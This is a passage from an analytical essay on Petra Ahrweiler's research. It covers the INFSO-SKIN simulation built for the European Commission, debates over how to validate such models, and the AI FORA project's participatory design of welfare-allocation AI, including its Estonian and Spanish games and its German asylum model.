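Several of these results follow almost directly from the rules. If the total budget is fixed and each project has fewer partners to pay for, the Commission can fund more projects. The team also concluded that the Commission could choose its themes on political grounds without harming the network. But the model could not have shown that dropping one particular field would damage the others, because it divides knowledge into equally large themes that differ in little except their numbers. The simulation is most useful for estimating the size of side effects, such as the loss of SMEs when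 consortia grow, which is difficult to do without it.

### Working with the client

The team spent about six of the study's twelve months agreeing on the questions with the Commission's officials. The officials had moved on from the questions in their own tender and disagreed about which new ones mattered most. They also wanted different changes to the model, some of which would have taken longer than the project itself. In 2019 Ahrweiler returned to these lessons in a paper with Gilbert and another colleague about designing models with policy clients.

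The officials' wishes had good effects too. They would not trust a program they could not follow, so the team named the model's rules after the official funding rules. The officials also did not want to read endless tables or watch a single 48-hour run, and the team admitted that it needed better ways to present results.

The hardest discussion was about wording, because the officials wanted recommendations and the researchers preferred to report findings. The researchers held this view partly because the model could not predict very much and partly because they thought political choices were not theirs to make. Ahrweiler later promised only "weak prediction" from such simulations, meaning that they help people understand a complex system and find points where policy can intervene. The final report contained recommendations, and the Commission accepted it. The officials never told the team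 whether the report had influenced Horizon 2020.

### Who decides whether a model is good?

Critics could object that nobody can validate a model like this well enough to base policy on it, because it has many settings and different combinations of rules might reproduce the same data. The test of INFSO-SKIN was also easier than it appears from the table, because the team used data from the same six calls to set up the model and to check it. The average project length, for instance, matches almost exactly because the modellers entered it themselves.

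Ahrweiler and Gilbert had already replied to the general form of this objection in *Caffè Nero* (2005). They compared a scientific simulation to a branch of the Caffè Nero chain in Guildford, near Gilbert's university, which imitates a Venetian café. One could check the imitation by measuring the noise or counting the tables. But one author thought of a Venetian café as a quiet place to read the newspaper, and the other as a lively place to talk, so the same noise level would make the imitation seem accurate to one and inaccurate to the other. Observations depend on what the observer expects, and several theories can fit the same facts.

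Ahrweiler and Gilbert proposed to judge a scientific model by whether the community that uses it gets what it wanted from the real thing, so some models can still be better than others. Customers judge the café in the same way. Even those who have never been to Venice can argue about it, because they share an idea of what it should offer. Ahrweiler and Gilbert's scientific example was Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which neighbourhoods divide by colour even though the residents are fairly tolerant. Attempts to confirm it in real cities have had little success, but researchers still value it because it keeps producing new ideas.

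This describes well how people come to trust a model, but it is a weak standard for policy advice. Schelling's readers wanted ideas, which a model can supply without being accurate. The Commission wanted to know what would happen if it changed its rules, and a satisfied client can be wrong about that. The officials in Brussels evidently agreed, since they would have rejected a "toy model" and demanded a close match with their own data. In practice, then, the user community brought back the comparison with reality that the theory was supposed to replace. The user community also left out the universities and small firms that would have to live with the new rules. They were agents in the model but had no seat on the committee that approved it. In her later work on welfare, Ahrweiler tried to involve the people affected.

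Some researchers in the field did not want to move away from data. Boero and Squazzoni complained in *Does Empirical Embeddedness Matter?* (2005), published in the same issue of the journal, that people too often regard agent-based models as abstract thought experiments. Flaminio Squazzoni was also the first author of the 2020 call to action on pandemic models, which Ahrweiler and Gilbert signed. It called for modellers to make their work more transparent, accessible and rigorous, and for the holders of reliable data to release them faster.

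Unlike the Commission in Brussels, governments had to decide within days and with poor data, so they could not spend half a year discussing the right questions. The users of the models were in effect whole populations, who could not sit on a steering committee. The call to action therefore relied more on other scientists being able to check the work than on the client's satisfaction. INFSO-SKIN only partly meets this stricter standard. The team put the model online for anyone to download, but the Commission refused to make its database generally available. Outsiders could therefore run the program but not repeat the calibration.

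## What did AI FORA find, and what does she think AI in welfare should be?

AI FORA studied how nine countries decide who receives public services, a process called social assessment, and tried to work with the people affected to design AI for these decisions. Ahrweiler concluded that each society has to negotiate its own rules, that people who depend on welfare must take part, and that AI should then help officials apply those rules. The project only partly put this into practice. One of the nine cases produced a trained AI prototype, as a demonstration.

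The Volkswagen Foundation provided about €1.5 million, and the project ran for three and a half years until December 2024, according to Mainz University's March 2025 press release, *How could artificial intelligence be used globally to increase fairness*. The partners included Gilbert's university, Surrey, and the German AI research centre DFKI. An early description, the University of Augsburg's *AI FORA*, lists only Germany, Estonia, Spain, India, China and the United States. Ukraine, Nigeria and Iran joined later, Iran with its own funding.

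The researchers worked with vulnerable groups in "Safe Spaces" at Benedictine monasteries, including Kylemore Abbey in Ireland. *Summary*, Luque Capellas and Wurster's (2024) report on a workshop in Washington, records Ahrweiler's reasoning that people left without help by a welfare system know most about its failures but are rarely in a position to be heard. AI FORA was supposed to give them a part in the design. The SKIN study for the European Commission had not done this for the people affected by its rules.

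### Why one system will not do

Ahrweiler argues that social services exist to reduce disadvantage but never have enough money for everyone, so giving a service to applicants with certain attributes means refusing it to others. In a chapter of the project's first volume, *Participatory Artificial Intelligence in Public Social Services* (2025), she and two colleagues therefore called the selection "per se discriminatory". On this view, every system is biased, and the bias differs between societies. Who counts as needy or deserving depends on culture and changes over time, and people within one country disagree about it too. An AI system with one fixed set of criteria would impose one society's answer on all the others.

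The usual way of building such a system makes matters worse because it trains a machine-learning model on past decisions, including the unfair ones. Ahrweiler told her audience in Washington that fair training data do not exist, so researchers and the people affected have to create them.

The argument against a single system is convincing, but it depends on a very broad sense of "discriminatory". A nursery that gives priority to the children of single parents discriminates between applicants, but few people would call that an injustice. This does not make all criteria equally defensible. In Washington, Ahrweiler proposed that the bias should be one that each culture widely accepts. But a widely accepted bias can still wrong the people at the bottom, as does the influence of caste on benefits in India, which Mainz University gave as an example of cultural difference.

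The university also gave a misleading example in the press release, writing that a "good citizenship" score determines access to social services in China. China has no such national score. Its social credit system consists mainly of company records and blacklists, such as those of people who ignore court judgments, although some cities have tried points schemes for residents. The China chapter in Ahrweiler's 2025 volume is instead about a "community virtual nursing home" in Shanghai.

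### From existing rules to a prototype

Ahrweiler and Gilbert, in *Participatory Modelling and Simulation to Improve AI-based Public Social Services*, the second volume (2026), set out the project's method in seven steps:

1. Researchers map how a service currently chooses its recipients, including points where bias may enter.
2. They write down the existing ruleset, the explicit criteria for deciding on applicants, and build an agent-based model in which simulated applicants and social workers follow it.
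3. Stakeholders play a serious game, one designed to draw out their views, in which they judge applicants and propose better rules.
4. The researchers run the new rules in the model and show the players the effects, and the players revise their proposals.
5. The researchers apply the old and new rules to a synthetic population, invented people whose statistics match those of the real population, to see who would gain and who would lose.
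6. They train a machine-learning model on the decisions that the new rules produce.
7. Stakeholders review the prototype's decisions, and policymakers can use the results when they develop a real system.

A model trained in this way does not learn the prejudices of past officials, though it can learn those of the people who agreed on the rules. It is also unclear why machine learning is needed, since an ordinary program can apply explicit rules exactly and outsiders can read it, while a neural network only approximates the rules and is harder to inspect. Ahrweiler and Gilbert describe the resulting tool as transparent and traceable, which is true of the rules but not necessarily of a network trained on them.

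### The Estonian game

The Estonian Unemployment Insurance Fund has a tool called OTT that helps its consultants judge how much support a jobseeker needs. The researchers could find few details of the real algorithm, so Martha Bicket of Surrey designed a game around a points system that only loosely resembles it. They also had little access to the fund's consultants and clients. Eighteen master's students, aged 28 to 52, played the game in Tartu in October 2024, 15 as jobseekers and three as consultants. None had used the fund's services.

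Under the first ruleset, clients received one point for each year of work experience, three for fluent Estonian, one for each additional language, three for a driving licence and one to five for education. Clients with more than 20 points were classed as green, those with fewer than 10 as red, and those in between as yellow. A high score suggested a good chance of finding work and so, presumably, less need for support.

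Suppose a client has worked for 18 years, speaks only Estonian, has no education beyond school and cannot drive. She scores 18 + 3 + 1 = 22 and is classed as green, even if she is seriously ill.

The players could then change the rules, choosing up to two changes from a prepared list in the second round and as many as they liked in the third. The full list limited work experience to five points, took off three points for each dependant and half a point for each month out of work, and let the consultant deduct up to ten points for poor health. The thresholds fell to 10 and 5. If the client in the example has no dependants and has only just lost her job, she now has 5 + 3 + 1 = 9 points before the consultant considers her health. The consultant can then leave her in yellow with 6 points by deducting three, or put her in red with 4 by deducting five.

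The same thing happened in the game, where clients with identical profiles received different results because the consultants rated their health differently. As the rules covered more personal circumstances, the players focused more on their own characters' needs and less on how the fund should share out its resources. They wanted consultants to be free to ask further questions, and suggested a decision tree in which each question depends on the previous answer. Some feared that if the fund explained its algorithm fully, clients with good digital skills would learn to trick it.

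Ahrweiler concluded that adding variables does not automatically make an algorithm fairer, and the game supports this well. The game is much weaker evidence of what Estonian jobseekers consider fair, because the jobseekers were played by students, who could choose only from changes the researchers had written in advance. The method calls for the agent-based model to come before the game, but the final version was finished in November 2024, a month after it. Nobody trained an AI system on the students' rules.

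### How far the other cases got

Only the Spanish case went further. Local authorities in Catalonia have been trying out the Self-Sufficiency Matrix, a tool that scores people with complex needs on 13 dimensions of their lives. In May 2023, social workers and other stakeholders played a game using a simplified version with six attributes, such as income, housing and health, and a limited budget. The participants judged identical applicants quite differently, and social workers turned out to routinely use criteria that were not in the official tool. The participants agreed that the agencies needed common training.

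Albert Sabater and his colleagues in Girona also compared rounds under the old and improved rules. Of the 12 applicants they list, eight got worse under the old rules, while all 12 got better under the improved ones. They called the improved rules highly effective. But the applicants began the two rounds with different scores, and anyone who receives support in the model automatically gets better. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the starting scores.

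The project team then trained a prototype neural network on data from the improved Spanish rules. Bicket called this a demonstration and wrote that only Spain had completed the full sequence. But her version of the sequence ends with the training, and neither she nor Ahrweiler reports that stakeholders reviewed the network's decisions, as the seventh step requires, or that anyone else validated the network.

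In Germany, Elisabeth Späth and her colleagues modelled the asylum procedure from registration to appeal. They varied the workload at which officials became overstretched and ran the model 1,000 times for each setting. About 55 or 56 per cent of appeals succeeded in the three settings where officials were more easily overstretched, and just under 50 per cent in the best-equipped one. Ahrweiler took this to show that overstretched authorities make more mistakes. That is plausible, but the modellers had already assumed it by giving applicants whose official was overworked a 70 per cent chance of appealing and a 70 per cent chance of winning.

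The German model also contains no AI. The asylum office has used software since 2017 to identify applicants' origins from their dialects, but the researchers had too little information about how much it influences decisions. They warn that AI could make the asylum procedure more opaque, based on interviews and group sessions with refugees and the professionals who support them. One of these professionals doubted that even a perfectly functioning AI would help much, because political guidelines largely determine which nationalities receive protection.

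The other two simulations had no participatory element. In the Iranian model, cash subsidies helped poor households in the short term, but inflation and sanctions eroded the benefit. In the Indian model of food rations, more inspections reduced corruption. The project also planned models for Ukraine, China, the United States and Nigeria, but lacked the resources to build them.

In her closing chapter, Ahrweiler wrote that the findings confirm the project's central hypothesis that involving stakeholders makes AI-supported decisions more transparent and brings them closer to ethical values. That claim is too strong, because nobody compared a system designed with stakeholders to one designed without them, and the Iranian and Indian cases could not test the hypothesis at all. The Spanish and Estonian games do show that people who apply the same rules can disagree about what the rules mean, and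 that a few hours of play can reveal such disagreements. Ahrweiler acknowledged many of the limits herself, including poor administrative data, small groups of participants and a lack of evidence about long-term effects.

### How policymakers responded

Policymakers were interested, but Ahrweiler reports that they changed little. Spanish administrators recognised the inconsistencies from their own experience but were short of money and technical expertise. In Germany, officials and refugee organisations saw uses for AI in translating, recognising qualifications and giving refugees clearer information. They also warned that poor data could make the asylum procedure unfair at every stage.

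The managers of the Estonian fund received the case study's results. Ahrweiler wrote that this enabled them to improve how they implement their system, but she did not say what they changed. Eight experts from other Estonian institutions attended a separate workshop and thought that the country first had to fix the problems with its data. Public bodies often could not exchange data, and about 30 per cent of data-related posts in the public sector were vacant.

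Ahrweiler described the Washington workshop of May 2024 as informing "policy representatives of the White House and others". Luque Capellas and Wurster list two participants from policy practice, an agent of US Customs and Border Protection and Duane Blackburn of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Neither represented the White House, though Blackburn had worked there earlier in his career. He told the modellers that policy people care only about a project's results and how useful they are, not how it was designed or run. This is awkward for AI FORA, because its claim to fairness depends on how people arrived at the rules.

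### Participation washing and unfair agreements

Consulting people can also do harm if it merely makes a decision look democratic. In her closing chapter, Ahrweiler discusses Abeba Birhane and colleagues' (2022) warning against "participation washing", which she understands as participation that doesn't affect the decision. She replies that participants must be able to see that their contribution makes a difference, and she wrote that participatory methods create legitimacy only when they demonstrably shape outcomes.

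AI FORA has not yet met this standard, since she names no welfare rule that an authority changed because of the project. However, a research project cannot make a government adopt its proposals, and she describes the result in Spain as readiness for change. She wants governments to make participation permanent through citizen panels and design workshops, and to employ "knowledge brokers" who can explain research to officials. But an authority can ignore a permanent panel as easily as a single workshop, unless it has to justify departing from the panel's advice.

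A harder problem is that people may agree on unfair rules. Ahrweiler's method offers some protection, because people who lost out under the old rules help to write the new ones, and the simulation can show who would lose out under the new ones before anyone is harmed. She also wants authorities to keep checking and revising the rules. Still, a simulation cannot determine whether a loss is unjust, and vulnerable people may be a minority in the workshop, as they are outside it.

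Asylum is the hardest case for her view that the right bias is one the culture accepts, because applicants are judged by the criteria of a society they come from outside. Ahrweiler wrote that any use of AI in the German case needs a framework that protects human rights. This is a better answer than relying on cultural acceptance alone, since human rights limit what a majority may decide, but it also means that fairness cannot depend entirely on culture.

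### Her public views on AI

Ahrweiler accepts that welfare authorities may automate routine yes-or-no decisions, but in complex or ethically sensitive cases she wants AI to support human judgement, not replace it. She considers the EU's 2024 AI Act, which includes requirements for transparency and human oversight, necessary but insufficient. She fears that without good data and the continuous involvement of the people affected, authorities will treat its requirements as a formality. With Blanca Luque Capellas, she has also proposed applying the AI FORA method to climate policy, using smart water meters during droughts as an example.

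She had written briefly about AI policy before the project. In a six-page paper, *The future of artificial intelligence*, Frank and Ahrweiler (2018) discussed how AI would affect policy research, the study of how governments make policies and why these succeed or fail. They argued that AI was already influencing the part of this work that informs political debates and decisions. The paper appeared in the Mercator Science-Policy Fellowship-Programme's *Whither Artificial Intelligence?*, a collection that grew out of a public debate in Brussels.

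Ahrweiler lists two further contributions, both on governing AI: a three-page piece from 2020 on an interdisciplinary approach, and another from 2021, "AI Governance for the People", which she wrote with Martin Neumann. Both appeared in yearly reviews by the Shanghai Institute for Science of Science, whose researchers also wrote AI FORA's China chapter. In 2024 she and Sabater wrote "Empowering Societal Engagement in AI", a policy brief for the G20 summit in Brazil. They wrote it for the T20, the network of think tanks that advises the G20.

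Ahrweiler also wrote a novel, *Angels and Other Cows* (2024), to introduce the themes of AI FORA to lay readers. In her CV she calls it "inclusive science communication". It appeared in the Springer series that she edits, which accepts fiction alongside research, though an academic publisher is an unusual choice for reaching readers outside universities. A second novel, a fantasy that will complete the AI FORA series, is due in 2027.
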